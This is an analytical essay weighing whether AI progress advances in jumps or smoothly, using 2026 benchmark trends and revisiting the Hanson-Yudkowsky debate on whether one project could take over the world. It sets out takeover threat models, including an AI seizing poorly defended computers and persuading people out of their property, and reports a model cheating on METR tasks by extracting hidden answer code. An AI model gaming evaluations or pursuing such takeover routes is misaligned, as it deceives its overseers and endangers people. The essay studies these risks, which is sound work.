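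Jumps also tended to coincide with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen trends had a sharp change in rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before 1987 and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterward. But progress can speed up greatly without a large jump. Around the time of the first jet-powered car, the land speed record's annual gain increased from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour, yet no single record was more than ten years ahead of the long-run trend.

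### Small steps toward a threshold

The first atomic bomb was the result of many small advances, but the explosive yield stayed at zero through years of work and then rose to about 22 kilotons in one test. Nuclear fission requires a critical mass of material, so a bomb with slightly too little of it produces no nuclear explosion at all. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* warns against attributing the suddenness entirely to this physics, because scaling up the production of uranium and plutonium was also part of the progress. A reader replied that writers can make any jump disappear by choosing the right measure and period.

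This is a serious objection to Hanson because it holds even if his first premise is true. Even if every advance is small, ability can jump when the last necessary part is in place. Suppose a job has 100 steps and fails if any step fails. A machine that gets each step right 95 percent of the time finishes the job 0.6 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it finishes 37 percent of the time, and at 99.9 percent, 90 percent of the time. Gradual improvement in the steps can therefore turn a machine that is useless to an employer into a reliable one.

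Two of the ten large jumps happened in a similar way. The Wright brothers' 1903 airplane flew at about 30 miles per hour, a speed ocean liners averaged by 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. But airplanes could not fly the necessary 1,600 miles or so until 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as ships. The transatlantic speed record therefore jumped, even though airplanes had improved steadily over those sixteen years.

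With missiles, physics made a jump in the speed of crossing the Atlantic almost unavoidable. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it has to reach about 7,000 knots to cross the ocean, far faster than any airplane of the time. Grace points out that someone following the progress of rockets could have predicted this jump, because rocket speeds were rising faster than airplane speeds and the speed needed to cross an ocean was easy to calculate. Someone who looked only at the record for crossing the Atlantic would have had no warning.

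## Whether AI itself has advanced in jumps or steadily

People use "AI progress" to mean advances in ideas, capability or scores, which can mislead because one can jump while another rises steadily. Ideas, such as a new design for a neural network, come one at a time and vary greatly in size. Capability is what a system can do, and it depends on computing power and data as well as ideas. A score is the share of a particular test that a system gets right. If developers need years to exploit a large idea, capability may rise gradually. Even then, a score can go from almost zero to almost perfect within months, much as the record for crossing the Atlantic jumped in 1919 after airplanes had improved steadily for sixteen years. Hanson's smoothness claim is about ideas and capability, but most of the evidence people cite against it consists of scores.

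### From ability to score

Researchers who compare models across many tests usually connect ability and score with a logistic curve. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses this form for the chance that a model answers a question correctly:

chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a controls how sharply success depends on ability. Suppose a is 1 and ability rises by one unit every three months.

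| Months | Ability minus difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 1.8% |
| 3 | −3 | 4.7% |
| 6 | −2 | 12% |
| 9 | −1 | 27% |
| 12 | 0 | 50% |
| 15 | 1 | 73% |
| 18 | 2 | 88% |
| 21 | 3 | 95% |
| 24 | 4 | 98% |

Ability grows at the same rate throughout, but the score gains 10 points in the first six months and 46 in the six months around the middle. A researcher can recover ability from a score p by taking the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which rise in a straight line when ability does. Todd learned from his own forecasts that a move from 2 to 4 percent is nearly the same step as a move from 10 to 20 percent. The first adds 0.71 to the log odds and the second adds 0.81, while a move from 10 to 12 percent adds only 0.20.

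The rise is steeper when a is larger, since going from 5 to 95 percent takes 5.9/a units of ability. Scores can therefore go from near zero to near perfect very quickly on a test where every question needs the same skill, while they rise more gradually on a test with a wide mix of easy and hard questions.

The way people build tests adds to the effect. A test is useful only if current models do badly on it, and some tests, such as Humanity's Last Exam, include only questions that the best models of the day got wrong. Scores on new tests therefore start near the bottom of the curve. Models passed the human baseline on GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018, in about a year. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored 44 percent in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86 percent in 2023. Each time, researchers replaced the old test with a harder one, and scores began another steep rise.

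Log odds are only one possible scale. The essay *General capability* argues that no measure of AI ability has natural units. A small gain in a benchmark score can reflect a large gain in capability, or the reverse, and the intervals on a composite index depend on modeling assumptions, as they do for IQ. This is a fair objection to the claim that AI's "true" ability grew smoothly. A scale can still be useful for forecasting if progress on it has followed a straight line and continues to.

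### Chess and image recognition

Chess has the longest record on a consistent scale. Under the logistic curve used for chess ratings, a player rated D points above an opponent should average a score of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) per game. MIT's program Mac Hack was rated about 1,500 in 1967, the level of an ordinary club player. Belle reached master level in 1983 with about 2,250, and Deep Thought had about 2,550 at the end of the 1980s. Deep Blue was roughly level with Kasparov, at about 2,800, in 1997. These ratings come from different lists, but they imply gains of 30 to 50 points a year for three decades. AI Impacts found no jump equal to ten years of progress in the best programs' ratings between 1984 and 2018. The largest, in 2008, equaled about four years.

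The public remembers Deep Blue's 1997 win over Kasparov as a sudden event, but it came partway through a gradual improvement in chess programs. Kasparov won both games against Deep Thought in 1989, beat Deep Blue by 4 to 2 in 1996 and lost the 1997 rematch by 3½ to 2½. At a gain of 50 Elo points a year, a program needs 16 years to go from an expected score of 9 percent against him to 91 percent. The match that makes headlines is the one just past the midpoint of that period, when the program has become slightly stronger than he is.

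Image recognition is a harder case for Hanson. In the ImageNet competition, programs had to name the main object in a photograph from 1,000 categories, with five guesses allowed. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet cut the error rate to 15.3 percent, while the runner-up had 26.2 percent, slightly worse than the previous year's winner.

| Year | Winner's error rate | Log odds of a correct answer | Gain in log odds |
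|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | 0.93 | – |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 1.06 | 0.12 |
| 2012 | 15.3% | 1.71 | 0.65 |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 2.02 | 0.31 |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 2.63 | 0.61 |
| 2015 | 3.6% | 3.29 | 0.65 |

AlexNet's gain equaled more than five years of progress at the previous year's rate, although one earlier interval is a poor basis for a trend. AI Impacts also examined this case and did not count it as a ten-year discontinuity. More notably, progress never returned to its earlier pace. The gains in 2014 and 2015 were about as large as the one in 2012, so AlexNet is better described as the start of a faster trend than as an isolated leap.

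The main idea was also old. Researchers had trained networks of this type to read handwriting in the 1980s. AlexNet's creators had far more labeled photographs, and they trained their network in less than a week on two gaming graphics cards. Many later improvements reduced the computation the method needed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 15 months.

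### Scaling laws and "emergent" abilities

The next famous idea was the Transformer. Before 2017 the leading language programs were LSTMs, networks that read a text one word at a time and carry a summary forward. A Transformer compares all the words in a passage with each other at once, using attention, a mechanism that translation programs had used since 2014. Its inventors presented it as a better translator that was quicker to train, and its first results were good but not astonishing.

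Its importance became clear as developers made it larger. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's prediction error, or loss, falls along a smooth curve as its size, data and computation increase. These "scaling laws" have roughly this form:

loss = E + k·C^(−α)

C is the computation used in training, E is the part of the loss that no amount of computation removes, and k and α are constants. Gundlach and colleagues measured α at about 0.093 for a modern Transformer. On this curve, the avoidable loss falls smoothly as computation increases, with no jumps. Ten times the computation removes about 19 percent of the avoidable loss, and removing half of it takes about 1,700 times the computation.

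Particular skills, though, seemed to improve in jumps. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, on which models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size, and then did well. They called an ability emergent if it was "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models." Many readers took this as evidence that scaling could produce dangerous abilities without warning.

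Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford replied in 2023 that the suddenness came mostly from the scoring. Over 92 percent of the apparent cases in one large collection used either of two strict measures, one of which counted an answer only if every character was right. Under that measure, a model whose accuracy on each digit rises from 50 to 90 percent goes from 3 to 59 percent of five-digit answers correct. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave credit for partly correct answers, most of the jumps turned into smooth curves. They also produced "emergence" in image models by choosing a strict enough measure.

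Their explanation covers much of the original evidence, but not all of it. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that on certain tests models scored no better than chance until their loss fell below a threshold, and that smoother scoring did not remove the effect. Users may also care about strict scoring, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. In practice, developers can predict a model's average loss very well before training it, but they are much worse at predicting when a particular skill will become good enough to use.

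### How much came from a few ideas

If Hanson is right about ideas, most progress in algorithms should come from many small improvements. Gundlach and colleagues tested this for language models. They measured each innovation by its compute-equivalent gain. If a new method matches the old one with a tenth of the computation, the gain is 10. Anson Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at about 22,000, or a doubling every eight months.

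Gundlach and colleagues started with a small modern Transformer and removed one improvement at a time, such as its way of tracking word order or its training schedule. Most of these improvements gave less than a twofold gain. All the changes they tested, including the switch from LSTMs, produced a combined gain of 7.9 times. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements' effects partly overlapped.

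That left most of the 22,000 unexplained. They then trained models of several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending the curves to the computation used by leading models gives a gain of about 77 times in 2017. By 2023 the gain was 352 times, even for an early Transformer whose developers divided their computation poorly between model size and data.

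| Source of the gain, at 2023 scale | Factor | Share of the total on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to early Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data (2022) | 3.7 | 16% |
| All the other improvements counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

One idea accounts for nearly three quarters of the algorithmic progress that Gundlach and colleagues could explain, and two account for 88 percent. They conclude that algorithmic progress is more "punctuated" than smooth trends suggest, with long periods of refinement between rare changes of design.

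The extrapolation is long, however. Their largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, and the fitted curves begin at training runs about a million times smaller than those of 2023. A slightly different slope for LSTMs would greatly change the factor of 352, and researchers have spent far more effort tuning Transformers. The total also falls short of Ho and colleagues' estimate by a factor of 6.5. Better data or many small innovations that nobody tested could explain that gap, in which case progress was less lumpy than the table implies.

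These results count against Hanson's view of ideas, at least in this field and period, but they support his view of capability. The Transformer's advantage was less than the full factor of 352 in 2017 and grew as developers spent more. The computation used for notable models was meanwhile rising by a factor of 4.1 a year, so even a sudden gain of a factor of 77 would have equaled only about three years of that growth. By one estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite, the later switch to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, gave about a factor of 10, or a little over a year and a half of growth. Neither gain comes close to the ten years that AI Impacts required for a substantial jump.

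Growth in computation also reduces the share of progress that any one idea accounts for. Computation grew by about seven orders of magnitude over the decade, compared with three and a half for the algorithmic gains in the table. Counting both, the Transformer contributed about 24 percent of the progress. That is a lot for one invention, but the rest came mainly from better chips, larger budgets and smaller innovations.

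A smooth trend in algorithmic efficiency can also depend on the baseline used to measure it. Mixture of experts, a technique that activates only part of a network for each word, makes a Transformer about twice as efficient at any size. As these models get larger, they seem to gain 63 percent a year in efficiency when compared with an LSTM, but nothing after the initial doubling when compared with an ordinary Transformer. Much of what looks like steady progress in algorithms may therefore be growth in computation, and the apparent progress would slow if that growth slowed.

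### The faster trend since 2024

A jump raises the level of capability once, after which progress continues at the old rate. A change of slope raises the rate without immediately changing the level. The two can look alike for a few months, but a jump brings every later milestone forward by the same amount of time, whereas the lead over the old trend keeps growing after a change of slope.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its Capabilities Index rose by 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.5 a year afterward. The index combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Only 17 of the 149 models in the analysis set a new record, so the estimates are imprecise. The speedup could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the break could have come as early as March 2023. The analysis fitted two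 straight lines that were required to meet, so it could not have detected a jump, and it did not compare them with a smoothly accelerating curve. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* acknowledges that real accelerations may be more continuous than a single break.

In a more thorough study in April 2026, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted the results of later models. Progress had sped up on three of the measures. The best fit for those three was one straight line for reasoning models and another for the rest, with a one-off jump between them and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. Progress had not sped up on the fourth measure, which uses unusual machine learning puzzles and gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. The other three consist largely of programming and mathematics,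 where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models by trial and error. The acceleration may therefore cover a narrower range of abilities than an index of "capabilities" suggests.

METR's time horizons come from another logistic curve, which relates an AI's chance of success to how long a task takes a skilled person. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 or 80 percent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this is not a sharp limit. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

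Since late 2024, the doubling time of the 50 percent horizon has shortened from about seven months to about four, so the horizon now grows by a factor of 8 a year instead of 3.3. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a doubling time of 3.6 months from METR's November update and a horizon of about one working week for recent models, including GPT-6 Astra. Getting from GPT-5's horizon to 40 hours in thirteen months takes about four doublings, or one about every three months. This check is rough because METR changed its tasks in the meantime, but it suggests a steep trend rather than a jump.

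The measurements have become less reliable for the most capable models. In January 2026 METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but it had timed people on only five of them. The plausible range for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours, and Understanding AI quotes a METR researcher who called the measurement "extremely noisy." By May METR was warning that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. In June it found that GPT-5.6 Sol's result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. With errors this large, the chart would look much the same whether a model was a year ahead of the trend or exactly on it.

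In the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer tasks and some that require judgment. Progress on those was less impressive. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

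### The steepest rises of 2026

ARC Prize runs a series of reasoning tests made of puzzles that ordinary people can solve but AI at first cannot. Scores on the second test, ARC-AGI-2, rose sharply within about a year, but the rise was very steady when measured in log odds.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 score | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3% | −3.5 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | −0.5 |
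| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 2.5 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 3.1 |

The log odds rose by 3.0 in each of the first two seven-month periods, then more slowly as the score approached its ceiling. In December 2025, a forecaster could have used the two earlier scores ARC Prize had published to predict July's score almost exactly.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. The benchmark puts an AI into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the AI has to work out the rules and the goal. At its launch in March 2026, the best models scored under 1 percent. ARC Prize's leaderboard lists GPT-5.6 at 7.8 percent on July 9, Claude Opus 5 at 30.2 percent on July 24, and GPT-6 at 99.95 percent on September 2. GPT-6.2 reached 100 percent in November.

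Much of the last leap came from a change in the test setup. In the standard setup, a model keeps only its written notes between moves. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard setup and 99.9 percent in the adapted one. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent in the standard setup. The July scores date from before ARC Prize began reporting adapted results, so they are presumably standard scores too. The combined series runs from under 1 percent to 8, 30, 63 and then 70 percent, rising very fast and then slowing like a logistic curve.

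Older models could also do much better with different software around them. Bedi (2026), in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, reported that an agent running on GPT-5.6 won all 183 levels of the public games a week before GPT-6 Astra appeared. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, reported 99.95 percent with Opus 5. These results show that the ability to play the games largely existed before it appeared in the official score. The older models may still have been weaker than GPT-6 Astra, because the public games are easier to prepare for than the partly hidden set that ARC Prize uses for official scores.

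ARC Prize calls GPT-6 Astra a "step-function change," partly because models behaved in a more all-or-nothing way than it had expected. Once a model understood how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as a person, whereas ARC Prize had thought an AI might solve the games but need many more moves than people. GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96 percent of levels. In the logistic formula, this all-or-nothing pattern corresponds to a large value of a, which makes scores rise steeply once ability is near the difficulty of the games.

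Broad measures showed no jump as large. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts GPT-5.6 Sol at 162 on Epoch AI's index and GPT-6 Astra at 166. At the rate since 2024, four points are about three months of progress, and the models came out about two months apart. The leading score in November 2025 was 154, so it rose 12 points in nine and a half months, or 15 a year, almost exactly the trend Epoch AI had found before any of these models existed. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives both Sol and Astra 61 on a different index. An average over many tests can hide a jump in one ability, but a jump in nearly every ability would show up.

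Mathematics is a better candidate for a real break. The best score on FrontierMath rose from 24 to about 40 percent in 2025, an increase of about 0.75 in log odds. In the first nine months of 2026 it reached 94 percent, an increase of more than 3 in log odds and a rate more than five times as fast. Converting the scores to log odds therefore does not remove the acceleration. It was probably a change of slope in one field, since the index as a whole stayed on its trend.

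The most abrupt result comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which builds simulated company networks and lets models attack them with their safeguards switched off. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest of these networks, which has no planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into it. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, with a technical fault stopping the twelfth, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). No defenders were watching, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error gave the model a head start.

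A few runs on one network provide little evidence of how large the gain was, even though going from no successes to only successes looks like a discontinuity. If GPT-5.6 Sol also had 12 attempts, its true success rate could have been as high as 22 percent, and GPT-6 Astra's could be as low as 76 percent. These limits are 2.4 apart in log odds. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the same two models on graded hacking challenges. Success rose from 14 to 63 percent on easy challenges and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones, gains of 2.3 and 1.1 in log odds, while neither model solved any at the top level. GPT-6 Astra was therefore much better at hacking than its predecessor, but the improvement was less complete than the network results suggested.

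It is harder to say whether this gain was above trend. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the next two leading models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, beat even the faster trend, and that it was unclear whether they were an isolated break or the start of a new trend. AISI has also found that raising the limit on how much text a model may process changes how fast leading models appear to improve.

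On AISI's earlier network, where a full attack takes 32 steps, the average number of steps completed showed progress that a count of finished attacks would have missed. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, half the attack, before any model had finished it. AISI reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. A later version of the same model finished in 6 of 10.

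## Whether one project could overtake the world

A laboratory whose new model is suddenly much better at hacking has a lead over its rivals, but so far such leads have lasted only weeks or months. Foom would require a lead so large that one project could defeat everyone else combined. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about how likely that is, and the answer does not follow from how soon or how smoothly AI reaches human level.

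### The scenario

Hanson restated the foom scenario several times to identify which part he doubted. The version he wrote after the live debate, in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, goes roughly as follows.

1. There are many undiscovered insights into how to design a thinking system, and a system must be rebuilt to use them.
2. One research team finds a powerful insight and builds an AI around it.
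3. That AI finds further insights faster than all the other teams put together.
4. It rebuilds itself around each one, which makes it better at finding the next.
5. It becomes so good at learning that within weeks it knows more than the rest of the world, though it started out knowing almost nothing.
6. It takes over.

Someone can believe that AI will soon be far smarter than people and still reject the idea that one project could overtake the world. That scenario also needs a project that starts small, keeps its gains to itself, and improves faster than the whole outside world, including every rival AI. In *Foom Update*, a 2022 blog post, Hanson added that the scenario is dangerous because the AI in it acts on general goals of its own, and rewriting itself changes those goals in ways nobody can predict.

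Yudkowsky thought Hanson's summaries described only one of several routes. In another, an AI improving too slowly to matter breaks into poorly defended computers across the internet. With thousands of times more hardware, it might then improve quickly without any new insight.

### Yudkowsky's argument

His main argument was about feedback. Evolution built the human brain, and people used it to develop science, but science has not yet let them redesign the brain. An AI that can do AI research can redesign itself. Yudkowsky compared this to owning a bond. If the owner spends the interest, total earnings rise in a straight line, but if the owner buys more bonds with it, they rise exponentially. Progress that depends only on time, y = f(t), becomes progress that depends on what the system has already achieved:

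dy/dt = f(y)

Human knowledge has grown roughly exponentially with the same brains throughout, so he expected something faster once the thinking itself improved.

He did not expect every such loop to take off. Suppose each improvement leads to further improvements worth k times as much. If k is below 1, a first improvement worth 1 leads to a total of

1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k)

With k at 0.5, the total is 2 and progress stops. Lenat's Eurisko did something like this, improving a few of its own rules and then making little further progress. If k stays above 1, the total grows without limit. Yudkowsky thought a self-improving AI would either stall or explode, because a moderate pace would require returns to diminish at just the right rate.

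But the speed of the explosion depends on how long each round takes as well as on k. One of his examples was a lump of plutonium in which each neutron leads to 1.0006 others. The number of neutrons doubles in about 1,155 rounds, which take a tenth of a second. If each round were an AI experiment lasting a week, doubling would take 22 years. An AI that improves by editing its code in seconds could therefore take over before anyone reacted, while one with the same k that must wait months for each training run could not.

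Yudkowsky also argued from evolution. Chimpanzees share about 95 percent of their DNA with humans, and their brains have nearly the same areas, though smaller. The two lines separated only about five million years ago. Chimpanzees know some things people don't, such as how to fish for ants with a branch, but they don't do better than people in any science. A modest change in design therefore seems to have mattered more than any amount of accumulated knowledge. In 2011 he guessed that AI needed about ten more insights as large as Pearl's work on causality.

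Hanson thought the change had given people culture. The human population did not immediately become much larger, but people began to accumulate useful knowledge faster, and chimpanzees could not copy them. He said the rest of humanity would still outcompete a group of people with slightly better brains who were left alone in a forest. Both readings fit the evidence, since the ability to accumulate culture may have required a change in the brain. The comparison shows that one such threshold existed, but it is poor evidence that AI will meet another, and worse evidence that only one AI will cross it.

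Yudkowsky's third argument was that improvements would stay within the project that made them. In 2008, AI projects used very different designs and shared little beyond raw data. A chess programmer could download a database of games, but not another program's understanding of them. Even if two AIs with the same design saw the same apple, they would store what they learned in different forms. An AI could therefore change its own code much more easily than it could sell the change to an AI built differently.

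### Hanson's argument

Hanson compared a mind to a city. New York is badly laid out in many ways, but few people would move to a better-planned city built in the desert, because New York's value comes from everything already in it. Similarly, he expected an AI's ability to come mostly from what he called content, the vast stock of facts, skills and routines it has accumulated. On this view, a small project with a clever design would still lack the content.

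Hanson's historical example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team developed the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in the 1960s. Engelbart wanted computer tools that would help his team build better tools, which is close to the loop in Yudkowsky's argument. Engelbart foresaw many details decades early but lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that even a great idea needs thousands of small improvements from a large community before it is worth much.

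Hanson calculated that twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million, which he considered nowhere near enough for a tiny project to overtake the world. By the crude measure of money, a project that spends $10 million a year would need to grow about ten-million-fold, or about 23 doublings, to match a world economy of a little over $100 trillion.

Hanson expected the variety among AI designs in 2008 to disappear. He wrote that new technologies often start out in many incompatible forms and then converge on a few standards as people learn what works. Academics had little reason to make their programs compatible, but companies would have more. Once most AIs had similar designs, developers could share improvements, and the whole industry might grow very quickly without one firm leaving the rest behind.

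A small advantage might still be decisive in a competitive market. Carl Shulman, a guest contributor to the debate, had argued that if one company's ems ran 10 percent faster than anyone else's, every customer would buy from it. Yudkowsky brought this up at the live debate but conceded that 10 percent would probably not be enough in practice, though only because real markets are inefficient. He mentioned a study in which some factories were five times as productive as others and the worst took ten years to close.

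The debate's audience, at the trading firm Jane Street, was closely divided. Before the debate, 45 people sided with Yudkowsky and 40 with Hanson. Afterward, 32 sided with Yudkowsky and 33 with Hanson, and many more were undecided.

### Scoring the debate in 2023

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 essay, searches the book of the debate for predictions that later events had tested. For each one, it compares how surprised someone who believed Hanson and someone who believed Yudkowsky would have been by what happened.

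| Question | Better prediction | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc, Lenat's database of hand-written facts, a promising route to AI? | Yudkowsky | Modern AI has no need of it |
| Would AI come before ems? | Yudkowsky, by a little | Ems seemed as distant as in 2008, but both men had been very unsure |
| Could AIs easily share what they had learned? | Hanson | Developers reuse trained networks for new tasks and can merge some by averaging them |
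| Would one project's improvements help others? | Hanson | A better Transformer helps with speech, text and images |
| Would algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Hanson, who doubted it | Most progress since 2012 had needed far more computing |
| Would the right design make human knowledge unnecessary? | Unclear | AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games, but GPT-4 learned from a large share of human writing |
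| Would simple designs work across many fields? | Unclear | They do, but Yudkowsky had not clearly predicted it |

The author concluded that Hanson had done a little better, though someone who gave Cyc a lot of weight could call it a draw. The result was clearest on computing power. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind about as smart as a person's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. If so, a project in a basement could reach superhuman ability without buying anything. The systems that followed needed warehouses of specialized chips, which are expensive and hard to hide.

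The outcome of Cyc is awkward for Hanson because the project was his main example of the importance of content. He was right that AI would need an enormous amount of human knowledge. But language models learned it from text through a general method, while Cyc's staff had spent decades entering it by hand. Hanson had expected design, including the choice of learning method, to play a minor part.

Hanson's win on sharing is less secure. Readers of the essay objected that two language models cannot exchange what they know directly, and that developers usually train each new model from scratch. Both points are closer to what Yudkowsky predicted. But concentration depends more on whether rivals can catch up, which they can do in other ways, such as reading published research, hiring a competitor's staff, or training a model on another model's outputs.

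Some of these verdicts would look different now. Developers still start with human text, but models that they train further by trial and error have found proofs that no person had found. This supports Yudkowsky's position on the value of human knowledge. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the Transformer accounts for most of the explained gain in algorithms also supports him, because the Transformer was one big insight. But the Transformer's advantage was largest at a scale of computing that only rich organizations can afford, and its inventors published it.

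### Fast progress without a leap

Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected machine intelligence to make the economy grow very quickly, but disagreed mainly about whether one project would capture the gains. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, thinks progress will probably be continuous and still very fast, a possibility people often overlook when they treat the debate as a choice between a sudden, dangerous change and a gradual, safe one. In a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds, he defined a slow takeoff, which is slow only compared with foom, as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within a single year. Output would grow about 19 percent a year during the four-year doubling and 100 percent during the one-year doubling.

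Christiano's reasoning resembles Hanson's. Before anyone builds an AI that can transform the world, someone will probably have built a slightly worse one that people are already using. Rivals would then never be far behind, and a project in a basement would have no chance to overtake everyone else.

People could still lose control to many AIs at once. Yudkowsky made this point in 2008, when he told Hanson that it was much easier to argue that AIs would keep pace with one another than that humans would keep pace with the AIs as a group. Hanson answered that AIs would need laws and property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and could not easily exterminate people without endangering those institutions. *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, an essay in reply to Hanson, argues that property rights may not hold when one side is vastly more capable, and that even if they did,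 superintelligent AIs might be able to persuade people to give up their property or beliefs.

Hanson's argument has some force, since rich and powerful people today mostly leave the savings of the weak alone. But a group can keep its institutions and still exclude outsiders from them, as colonial powers did when they upheld property rights among their own citizens while taking land from the people they colonized. Evidence that AI advances smoothly, or that several companies share the lead, therefore counts against foom but is only weak evidence of safety.

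### The leading laboratories

In *Foom Update*, Hanson wrote that the best AI systems of 2022 were not much better than the second and third best, and that they did "basically zero self-reflection or self-improvement."

The first is still roughly true of the leading companies. The lead on ARC-AGI-3 passed from OpenAI to Anthropic and back between early July and early September 2026, and the two companies have also traded the lead on AISI's simulated attacks. But outsiders can't see how good a company's unreleased models are, so the true gaps could be larger.

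The leading AI companies are also no longer small. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in September. The world economy is about 1,700 times larger, so Anthropic's revenue would have to double about 11 times to match it, compared with 23 times for a $10 million project. Revenue is a poor measure of power, but a company of this size would need a much smaller advantage to overtake the world than the project in Yudkowsky's basement, and would find it far harder to grow unnoticed.

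Hanson's second observation is out of date. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. Taste, the researchers' term for choosing problems, designing experiments and drawing the right conclusions, is harder to automate.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured the last two of these skills by giving 20 AI models and 24 human experts the same eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing on a single chip. The same AI agent wrote all the code, so participants could differ only in which experiments they chose and how they read the results. The score compares how much computing a model and the best human expert needed to reach the same result. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert, so it would need about 17 hours of computing to match the expert's result from 40. The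 plausible range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.4 times.

This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of how much computing they used, has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no similar acceleration.

Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' final submissions and about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs, and found no component that was new to the research literature. The human experts invented nothing new either, so the test may leave little room for invention. Models and people mostly combined known methods. The best experts were better than the models at judging whether a result was real. They measured how much scores varied by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that, a check that one leading model rarely made.

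The problems were also unusually tidy, with fast and reliable scoring. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, though four problems are too few to confirm the drop. Other work suggests less tidy research is harder for AI. *rTaste* (2026) cites studies in which AI research agents often failed to finish experiments, reported results that their code did not support, and misjudged when they had enough evidence.

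Choosing what to work on may be harder still. Anthropic asked models to predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. It estimates that other researchers agree with the benchmark's answers 77 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, scored 60 percent, where guessing would give 50. The test had only 92 comparisons, so the margin of error is about ten points.

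The feedback that Hanson saw no sign of in 2022 now exists. Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into a published forecasting model as an illustration, not a forecast. In that model, the chance that better research taste alone would keep AI progress accelerating rose from 51 to 88 percent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. The calculation assumes that taste improves as fast in a laboratory's huge training projects as on one chip, which nobody has shown.

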